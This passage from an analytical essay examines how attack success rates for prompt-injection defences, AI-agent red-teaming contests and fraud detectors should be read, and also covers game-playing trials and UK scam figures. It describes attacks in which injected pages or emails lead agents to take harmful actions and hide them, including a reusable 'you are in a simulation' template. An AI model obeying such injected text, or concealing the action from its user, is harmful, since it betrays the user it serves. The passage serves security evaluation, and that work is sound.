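| None | 35% | 89% | – |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70% | 74% |
| In-Context Defense | 36% | 91% | 95% |

Adaptation explains little of WARD's failure. Its designers had hardened it against adaptive attacks that changed the text. WARD stopped every attack in the older fixed test but almost none in the new one, where the pop-ups hid their purpose, so results on one fixed test can be a poor guide to results on another.

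SnapGuard did fail because attackers adapted to it. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check on how plain the page looked, and an attacker can change the page's appearance.

SnapGuard had the lowest attack success rate on the new fixed test, but DeAction had the lowest against the adaptive attacker. The order also changed for agents that see only screenshots, where In-Context Defense ended up with a lower attack success rate than SnapGuard, 70 percent to 78. These reversals, unlike the Gemini results, give some support to the strong form of the claim. They may not have mattered much to a buyer, since all these defences usually failed against the adaptive attacker. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the first type of agent, while SnapGuard raised none.

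Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell to zero, but for the first type of agent, the retrained version flagged 77 percent of harmless pop-ups, up from 1 percent. The zero is also a static score, because it comes from tests on the standard pop-ups, not from an attacker who had adapted to the retrained version.

The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The standard pop-ups nearly always worked against it when it had no defence, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial agents. However, the pages that worked against this model also worked against two others, with average success rates of 84 to 95 percent.

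### Developers' own figures

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A single figure for the model would have hidden the difference between the coding environment and the graphical interface.

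Later models appear to do better. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection evaluation. However, these results are relative to other models, and a model that beats its predecessor can still fail often.

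*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play against models learning to resist it. On a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order.

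OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over all attempts in environments kept out of GPT-Red's training. Unlike WARD's retraining, this training did not cause needless refusals, and it did not affect the model's general abilities. The figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 57.1 percent, because that is a rate after 200 attempts.

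A failure rate of 0.05 percent is impressive, but it doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker trained to beat it. GPT-Red revises its prompts in response to the model's replies, but its own training ended before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. KataGo's networks also resisted the attackers they had trained on, then lost many games to retrained ones. The equivalent test here would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 Sol and measure the failure rate again. A low rate may also reflect a weak attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker automated attackers scored 0 percent against recent models that a better-trained attacker often defeated.

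### How strong an attacker to assume

The attackers in the 12-defence re-test had ample computing power and detailed knowledge of the defences, and they did not risk getting caught. Few criminals have all these advantages, and Apruzzese and colleagues object that real attackers use simple tactics. A defence that fails in the laboratory might still stop most attacks in practice.

Nasr and colleagues accept part of this, writing that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. For the rest, they appeal to a convention in security research that they trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Testers assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has enough computing power, so that the result reflects the defence's strength rather than the attacker's limits. The computing an attack requires can protect a system, as in encryption, where breaking a good code would take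 more than anyone has. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors offers no such protection.

The evidence mostly suggests that these attacks take little effort. When the search attacker succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The web-agent attacker had only ten tries per page. The attacker that learned from scores needed more computing because it had to train a model.

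The objection is stronger for detection, because these tests don't penalise attackers for failed attempts. An attacker who succeeds against a real company on the 46th try has already made 45 failed attempts, any of which could reveal the attack. PIGuard raised the median number of queries for Gemini from 13 to 46 and stopped the attack in 29 percent of cases. For a company that watches for failed attempts, PIGuard is more useful than its 71 percent failure rate suggests. It would help less against an attacker who could practise elsewhere first, as GPT-Red did before attacking the vending machine.

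The argument about budgets largely doesn't apply to a defence in which the agent settles all its actions before it reads any outside material, so that nothing in that material can add an action. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their re-test because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. In those cases a good score carries over to adaptive attackers, because it depends on how the system works and not on which attacks the tester tried. But the method suits only tasks whose steps the agent can plan in advance, and it noticeably reduces how much the agent can do.

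## Trials in which people are invited to beat the system

Most of the attackers in these re-tests were programs, though the 12-defence study also used a crowd of over 500 people. Open trials rely on such crowds. An organiser invites people to attack a system under set rules, often for a prize. Contestants have an incentive to win, but they also decide which targets to attack, how hard to try and when to give up, so the success rate depends on their choices as well as on the system's weaknesses.

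### A public prompt-injection contest

Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3 percent) succeeded.

Each scenario put an AI agent partway through an ordinary job, such as checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. The contestant wrote one piece of what the agent would read next, for example the text of a marketing email. That text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply to the user also had to give no sign that anything was wrong.

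Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. They saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any separate filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. But the attackers got only one message per attempt. The website hid the models' names and shuffled their order, so a model's reputation did not attract or deter attackers.

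Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5 percent of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed at 1.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 percent, while Kimi K2 was at 4.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.5 percent. The results look much worse when counted by scenario. In 12,000 attempts, contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

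The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but its reply passed the concealment check in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 passed the check in about a quarter of the attempts in which it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in roughly 2 percent of all attempts. Attempts that fail the check can still do harm, such as wiping a folder, although a user who notices the loss is better off than one who doesn't.

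### Steady growth from a few people

For every model, the number of successful attacks rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. Contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, even against the most robust models.

But the straight line does not mean that they kept finding new weaknesses, because Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates and counted a reworded attack as another success. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, 63 were near-copies of this template, and together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

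The 50 most active people made about 88 percent of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while the other contestants averaged fewer than 80. The 50 most successful people also accounted for about 88 percent of the successes. If these were the same 50 people, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's, and they won mainly by trying more often. The contest therefore measures what a few dozen very persistent people can do, and a different few dozen might have produced very different figures.

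### Attacks that transfer downwards

After the contest, the researchers replayed the 2,679 attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1 percent of the time.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a robust model exploits a more basic flaw, which other models share. Another explanation is that some scenarios are easier to attack. Opus 4.5 lost in only about a third of them, and if every model was weak in those, attacks from them would transfer well even if the attacks themselves were ordinary. Comparing attacks on robust and weak models within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations.

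An attacker who practises only on a weak model that anyone can download should not expect much success against the most robust ones. In Go, by contrast, the cyclic attack carried over from KataGo to other strong programs. Poor transfer from weak models does not protect a robust model from direct attack, and contestants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly did find ways in.

The replay turned attacks from a live contest into a static test, and this changed which model looked worst. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, failing on 2.5 percent of the replayed attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, easily the worst in the live contest, failed on 45 percent, fewer than Qwen3 VL (53 percent) or Nova 1 Premier (51 percent). Many attacks also failed when the researchers replayed them on the model they had originally worked on, so a success in the contest does not mean the attack works reliably.

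### Whether more capable models are more robust

Buyers could use ordinary benchmark scores to judge security if more capable models were also more robust. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Higher-scoring models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarizes the finding cautiously, stating that attack success did not correlate uniformly with capability.

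The data are too limited to establish the paper's further conclusion that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. With 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the result is compatible with a strong link or with none. The interval also treats the models as independent, although they come from nine developers and models from the same developer tend to share training methods.

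The paper's best example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Kimi K2. Both score around 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. But Kimi K2 cannot read images, so it was not tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often in those scenarios, at a rate of 16.2 percent. Without them, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

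The link between capability and robustness looks stronger within a model family. Opus was more robust than Sonnet, and Sonnet more robust than Haiku. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. A buyer choosing between one developer's models could reasonably lean towards the more capable one. When comparing models from different developers, though, the buyer would learn little about robustness from a science test and should look for results under attack.

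### Later rounds

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new scenarios. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with goals such as destroying data or making unintended payments. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes July benchmark figures for the chance that the same type of attack succeeds within a set number of attempts.

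| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

The gaps between developers are again large. Sol, the most capable version in the GPT-5.6 family, was also the most robust, but it was barely better than its predecessor. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38 percent of the time. The actual figure is 20 percent, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to break while others hold up however often the attacker tries.

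Sol's 3.1 percent is also about 60 times the 0.05 percent that OpenAI reported for it against GPT-Red. The tasks differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if training on GPT-Red's attacks protected Sol best against similar attacks.

Live contests still find weaknesses in every generation of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in the November 2026 Hazard Hunt contest, success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3 percent of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For a 2025 contest, Gray Swan reported a range of 1.47 to 6.49 percent. These ranges do not show a trend, because the models, tasks and contestants all changed.

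The change in contestants may matter most. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that clever contestants in the company's first contest, in September 2024, could usually break even the best models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A falling success rate could therefore mean that models have improved or that the contestants are weaker. Larger prizes may help attract skilled contestants. A contest that began in October 2026, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, offered $300,000.

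### Marines against a detector

In the best-known trial of this kind outside computing, eight US Marines tried to beat a system that DARPA's Squad X programme was developing to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it.

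For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system so that it could learn what people look like. On the seventh, Root challenged them to reach the robot and touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The Marines changed the detector's input without altering the detector itself. They had supplied its training data, so they knew more about what it had learned from than most enemies would. The changes were crude and required little besides time, though a human sentry would have caught the two giggling Marines at once.

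The episode is an anecdote, drawn from one official's memory of one day. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so the eight of them were not eight independent trials. There is also no comparison with Marines who simply walked up on the seventh day. If the detector would have missed some of them too, the disguises explain less of the Marines' success. The story is good evidence that soldiers can think of such tricks within a day, but not of how often the tricks work. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

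### Dota players against OpenAI

OpenAI twice let the public play its programs at Dota 2, a video game in which each player controls a hero and tries to destroy the other side's buildings. The first program, shown in August 2017, had learned a one-against-one version by playing against itself, and it beat several of the world's best players that week. One professional, Pajkatt, won a game against it by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI added that purchase to the program's training.

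OpenAI then let people at the tournament play more than 1,000 games against the program and try to win by any means. Its post *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked. The oddest was to repeatedly lure the program's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map until the program's undefended tower fell. Another was to buy two cheap items that gave the player a speed advantage and an early kill. The third was to land several attacks in quick succession at the start, which took great skill. OpenAI didn't report how many games the program lost, so readers can't calculate a loss rate from the post.

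The second program, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team of five heroes in a version of the game with fewer heroes to choose from. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. The program won 99.4 percent of them, and 29 teams won the other 42 games.

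We know less about how those 29 teams won than about the tricks of 2017. The low total suggests that none of them found a method any team could copy, since others would have had time to use it. But the teams played an average of just over two games each, and the attacker that beat KataGo needed thousands of practice games, so the 99.4 percent describes how the program did against opponents who had hardly studied it.

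### Speed, spread and selection

| Trial | Attempts | Times people won |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection contest, 2025 | 271,588 | 8,648 |
| Squad X | 8 Marines | 8 |
| Dota, one against one, 2017 | Over 1,000 games | No total given |
| Dota, five against five, 2019 | 7,257 games | 42 |

People found exploits quickly in most of these trials, within a day for the Marines and within days for the Dota players in 2017, but early results can still mislead. In the prompt-injection contest, successes against several models began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a template that worked and begun reusing it. An organiser who stopped at 4,000 attempts per model would have reported those models as safer than they were.

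Exploits can spread from person to person or from target to target. The luring trick in Dota could pass between people because it took patience more than skill. In the prompt-injection contest, exploits spread mostly across targets. Four of the five widely reusable templates each came from a single contestant, who applied it to one scenario after another. Contests may understate how fast an exploit would spread elsewhere, because contestants competing for the same prizes have little reason to share their methods, while criminals who sell theirs have more.

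Prize rules shape the results too. In a 2025 contest, Gray Swan ranked people by the number of different breaks and then by speed. Five contestants tied at 924, which suggests they had run out of things to break. This rule rewards beating many targets once, so contestants have no reason to check whether an attack works every time. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge llmail inject* (2025) describes a contest that gave bonus points for solving levels few other teams had solved. This pushes effort towards the strongest defences, which should make those defences' scores more trustworthy.

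A working exploit proves that a weakness exists, no matter who found it or how many people failed first. The average success rate is much less reliable because it depends on who enters. Beginners and half-hearted attempts lower it, so a determined attacker should expect to do better than the average contestant. In one set of totals published by Gray Swan, only 1,179 of 4,508 contestants ever succeeded.

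A trial that nobody wins is the hardest to interpret. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded. If these were independent attempts by equally able attackers, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05 percent. But 2,000 people averaging three emails each is a different test from 50 people averaging 4,800 attempts, and Willison cautions that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. The challenge also had only one goal, and results can differ between goals. The persistent contestants in Gray Swan's contest beat the earlier Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios but never in the other 24.

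## Fraud detection: what loss records and field experiments show

Fraudsters choose their own goals, keep what they take and report nothing, whereas in a contest the organiser sets the goal and counts every attempt. Payment companies have to judge their controls from their own records, and the controls affect what goes into those records.

### From risk score to label

When somebody places an order online, a machine-learning model estimates the risk of fraud from details such as the product, the price and the device. The seller's system then approves the order, rejects it or sends it to a human reviewer. According to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which draws on Microsoft's experience, the system typically has 20 to 1,000 milliseconds to decide. If it takes too long, the order generally goes through. Investigators also write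 rules by hand to cover new kinds of attack until the model has learned them.

The seller needs labels to train or test a model. Each label records whether an order was fraudulent. A reviewer can supply one within minutes or hours. Most other labels come from chargebacks, in which the cardholder disputes a payment and the seller bears the loss. These can take weeks or months to arrive. A rejected order gets a label at once, but that label reflects only the system's prediction.

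### How past data flatter a detector

Suppose 100 of last month's orders were fraudulent and cardholders have reported 60 of them so far. A new model flags 50 of those 60, so it seems to catch 83 percent of fraud. If it missed the 40 that nobody has reported yet, the true figure is 50 percent. Delayed reports can also make a model look worse, because the test counts any unreported fraud it flags as a false alarm. But the test will tend to overstate the model's performance if the frauds that take longest to be reported are also the hardest to detect.

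Testers can make the problem worse by dividing a year's orders at random into a training set and a test set, because the model then learns from frauds that came to light after the orders it is tested on. Mao and colleagues found that a fixed model in one Microsoft business did clearly worse on later orders than on orders from its training period.

Blocked payments cause a different problem, since no cardholder disputes a payment that never happened. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, points out that testers can therefore only suspect that a blocked payment was fraud. If they label every blocked payment as fraud, each honest customer turned away counts as a success for the existing system, and a new model can score well by copying that system's mistakes. If they leave blocked payments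 out, the test can't show whether the new model would let through attacks that the existing system stops.

A seller can get unbiased labels by approving a small random share of payments, whatever their score, as a control group, though this lets some fraud through. A cheaper method is to approve suspicious payments mainly where the expected loss is small or the model's prediction is uncertain, and then correct for the uneven sampling. With either method, labels arrive late, and some fraud is never labeled because the victims don't notice it.

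### Which changes come from fraudsters

Payment data change when fraudsters respond to being blocked, which is called adversarial drift, but they also change for ordinary reasons. Tax and colleagues suggest that timing can help tell the two apart. Fraudsters tend to use a successful attack more and more while giving up on those that fail, so the data shift gradually, whereas a redesigned payment page can change honest customers' data overnight. Fraudsters also retry old attacks now and then to check whether the defence still stops them.

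Timing is only a clue, though. Mao and colleagues note that fraudsters who find a loophole may place many orders before the seller closes it. Such a burst also looks sudden. A company's own controls can cause a shift too. Tightening the login check changes the mix of people who reach the payment page, so the payment model's data shift even though nobody who got through has changed their behaviour.

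Fraudsters have less freedom than the attackers in most laboratory work. An attacker can alter any pixel of an image, but a thief with a stolen card can't change the owner's past spending, which the detector compares with new payments. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a thief could still probe a detector by making payments on many stolen cards and seeing which cards it blocks. Each blocked card uses up part of the attack budget, so the price of stolen cards matters as much as computing power.

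### Adaptive systems in use

Sellers have built systems that adjust as fraud changes. At Microsoft, Mao and colleagues added recent fraud rates to their model's inputs, overall and for particular entities in a transaction, each measured over a short period and a longer one. When fraudsters turn to a new product, for example, its fraud rate rises, and the model gives orders for it higher risk scores without being retrained. In production tests on several businesses, this model traded off missed fraud against false alarms better than a fixed model trained on the same data. But it relies on chargebacks, which arrive late, so the most recent fraud rates always look lower than they are.

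Amazon uses a system described by Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*. It combines several risk scores into one, giving each a weight *w*, and updates the weights whenever it learns whether an order was fraudulent:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+aK(z-y)$$

Here *z* is 1 for a fraudulent order and 0 for an honest one, and *y* is the system's predicted probability of fraud. *K* determines how far each weight moves in response to the error, and *a* lets the system emphasize some orders more than others. Fraudsters who probe a detector tend to gather just below the point where it would stop them, so FraudFox learns most from orders close to that point.

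The system passes an order if its risk of fraud *s* is low enough for its price *v*:

$$s<1-\frac{vd-c}{v(m+d)+f}$$

The other terms are the profit margin *m*, the share of the price lost to a successful fraud *d*, the cost of an investigation *c*, and the cost of annoying an honest customer *f*. Suppose the margin is 10 percent, a fraud loses 90 percent of the price, an investigation costs $5 and an annoyed customer costs $20. A $50 order then passes if its risk is below 43 percent, but a $500 order passes only if its risk is below 14 percent. A fraudster who works this out can order cheaper goods, but will earn less from each success.

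The evidence that FraudFox works is thin. Butler and colleagues at Amazon show a chart on which losses are visibly lower with the system than without it, but they give no loss figures and don't explain how they estimated losses without it. In a separate test on artificial data, they swapped an accurate risk score with a nearly useless one partway through. FraudFox recovered, but a fixed model did not. The swap happened only once and did not depend on anything FraudFox did, so this was a test of natural drift.

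### Anticipating manipulation in Kenya

FraudFox reacts after fraudsters have changed their behaviour. Strategic classification is meant to anticipate the change, but Hardt and colleagues could test it only on simulated spammers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a large field experiment in Kenya that tested a similar idea on real people. Participants installed a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them based on that use. The researchers first paid people to change individual habits, which showed how hard each one was to manipulate. They then built decision rules that accounted for this difficulty and compared them with standard machine learning rules.

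The rules built to account for manipulation did better. The researchers designed their method to remain effective even when people know exactly how a rule works. They also registered the study publicly in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

This field experiment is better evidence than a simulation because the researchers observed how people responded instead of deciding it themselves. However, it covers only altered inputs, and the method requires the defender to measure how much money or effort each change takes. Fraudsters are unlikely to cooperate with that measurement.

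### Deepfakes and identity checks

Banks that open accounts online often ask applicants for a photo or video of their face. Two vendors of fraud-detection software, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, report in a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that criminals now use deepfakes at this stage. The vendors also report "selfie injections", in which the criminal feeds prepared images into the check instead of using the camera.

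Detectors that do well on standard collections of deepfakes can do much worse on those that people encounter. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. On this material, a standard measure of how well leading open-source detectors separate real from fake was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

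Most of the people who made this material were probably trying to fool viewers, not these detectors, so the drop mainly reflects newer tools and unfamiliar material. A fraudster who could test fakes against a bank's detector before applying might do even better. The detectors and the fakes have both changed since 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how today's products perform.

### How displacement hides in a good score

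Each of these systems protects one channel, and criminals can use another. If they attempt £100 of fraud in a channel where the bank stops 90 percent, the bank loses £10. If they then move £60 of those attempts to a channel where the bank stops 20 percent, its total loss rises to £52.

| | Attempted | Stopped | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: first channel | £100 | 90% | £10 |
| After: first channel | £40 | 90% | £4 |
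| After: second channel | £60 | 20% | £48 |
| After: both channels | £100 | 48% | £52 |

In this example, total losses rise fivefold even though the first channel's score stays at 90 percent and its losses fall. Displacement explains all of the £48 rise in the other channel's losses, but the first channel's losses fall by only £6, which could suggest that displacement explains only an eighth of the rise. Loss figures alone are therefore a poor test for displacement. A better test is whether attempts fell in the first channel.

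### Chip cards and remote purchases

British banks have published loss figures by type of fraud for many years. The table gives UK Finance's figures in millions of pounds. Remote purchases are those made with stolen card details online, by phone or by post, and remote banking fraud is theft by someone who gets into the victim's account.

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
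| Remote purchases | 432.3 | 452.6 | 412.5 | 423.5 |
| Remote banking | 137.0 | 197.3 | 143.5 | 104.4 |
| Authorised scams | – | 420.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

Criminals make counterfeit cards by copying the magnetic stripe, which is much easier than copying a chip. UK Finance credits chip cards with the decline in counterfeiting since 2008. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not fully adopted chips, so this fraud has been displaced from one place to another. Chips also do not protect purchases where the buyer types in the card number. By 2016, remote purchase fraud made up 70 percent of card fraud losses and counterfeits only 6 percent.

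Online shopping was growing over the same years and would have increased remote fraud even without the chip. Dividing total card losses by the published loss rate implies that card spending rose by about 40 percent between 2016 and 2025. If losses on remote purchases had grown at the same rate, they would have passed £600 million. Instead they fell slightly, and the loss per pound spent online probably fell further, since online spending has likely grown faster than card spending as a whole. So there is little sign that chips were still shifting fraud online in this period. Displacement probably contributed before 2016, but we can't separate its effect from that of growth in online shopping using these figures.

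After banks began sending customers one-time passcodes to confirm remote purchases, criminals began tricking customers into revealing them. With a passcode, a thief can make a purchase or add the stolen card to a digital wallet. The average loss per remote purchase fraud case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to the passcodes and related checks. But the number of cases more than doubled over the same period, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million.

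### Scams that the customer authorises

Authorised scams, the usual British example of displacement, are still growing. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised losses rose 22 percent from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised losses fell 2 percent to £343.5 million. Authorised scams now make up 48 percent of all losses, up from 35 percent in 2020.

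Unauthorised losses fell by only about £7 million while authorised losses rose by about £57 million, but the invented example shows that such a gap doesn't rule out displacement. Attempted fraud is more informative than losses. Attempted unauthorised fraud, which combines the fraud that succeeded with the fraud banks say they prevented, rose from about £2.25 billion in 2024 to £2.38 billion in 2025. Criminals therefore did not abandon unauthorised fraud in 2025, and much of the growth in scams seems to have come on top of it. In the first half of 2026 the total was £1.15 billion, slightly below half the 2025 figure, so a shift may have begun since. These totals are approximate because "prevented" fraud includes blocked payments, and nobody knows whether those payments were really fraudulent.

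The evidence is better for displacement between types of scam. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real person or company but the criminal diverts the money, for example by posing as a solicitor with new account details. Banks can catch some of these by checking whether the name matches the account. In the others, such as fake investments and goods that never arrive, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, so the name matches. Diverted payments fell from over half of scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

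Even here, displacement is unlikely to explain the whole change. From 2024 to 2025, losses to diverted payments fell by about £21 million, while losses in the other group rose by about £113 million. Losses in both groups depend on how much fraud the banks stop, and there are no figures for attempted scams of each type. The industry also knows little about how many scams begin. In the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, 58 percent of cases started on online platforms, where the bank sees nothing until the customer tries to pay.

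### A refund rule that changed banks' incentives

In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of domestic authorised scams. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, which gave receiving firms a new reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams over Faster Payments, the main system for instant bank transfers, was about 21 percent, or £73 million, lower in the first year than in 2023. Scam losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

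This seems to contradict the 19 percent rise in authorised losses in 2025. The main reason is that Frontier Economics counted scams by the date they happened, whereas the industry counts them by the date the firm closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take an average of up to 18 months to report them, so many of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began before the refund rule. When Frontier Economics sorted its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

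UK Finance (2026) replies that counting by the date of the scam misses scams that take a long time to come to light. This is fair, because the evaluation's main estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months. But the industry's method mixes scams from several years. The newest figures also make delay a less convincing explanation. Cases rose 25 percent in the first half of 2026, and about 69 percent of them were purchase scams, which victims usually discover quickly when the goods don't arrive. Some of the early improvement may be wearing off.

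The refund rule may also have moved some fraud elsewhere. It doesn't cover international payments, and Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses to international scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that increase had moved from domestic payments, it would cancel just over half of the £73 million fall. The consumer group Which? also points to sharp rises in scams using transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either. The Payment Systems Regulator accepts in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that "criminals are adapting".

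It is also uncertain how much of the domestic fall the rule caused, because the rule applied to the whole market at once and left no comparison group. The strongest evidence for its effect is that firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam payments cut them by 52 to 94 percent, compared with at most 23 percent for the five with the lowest rates. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but several firms also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had driven their spending on controls.

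### Keeping losses small

Banks can limit fraud even when criminals adapt to their controls. British card fraud fell from about 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Total fraud losses rose by only 6 percent between 2020 and 2025, much less than prices did. Both criminals and banks adapted throughout this period.

Retraining helps because many fraudsters continue an attack until it stops working. Tax and colleagues note that models trained on labelled fraud are particularly good at catching more cases of an ongoing attack, and that online sellers have enough computing power to retrain them every day. If a new trick would have worked for a year, a seller that stops it after a week still prevents most of the damage. In Go, by contrast, the attacker needed only one weakness that lasted until the end of the game.

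Delaying a payment gives the defender another chance to stop it after the model has made its decision. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had added new models, warnings and a way to hold risky payments before releasing them. Its losses were about 50 percent below its forecast, but a forecast is a weak standard of comparison and the firm changed several things at once. A limit on the size of payments may not stop a scam, but it reduces what the criminal can take before the victim or the bank notices. Limits should matter most for romance scams, whose victims make an average of 9.7 payments.

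People can also notice things that never appear in the payment data. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came into a bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A staff member called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them. UK Finance says the programme behind this call, which trains branch staff to spot scams, prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

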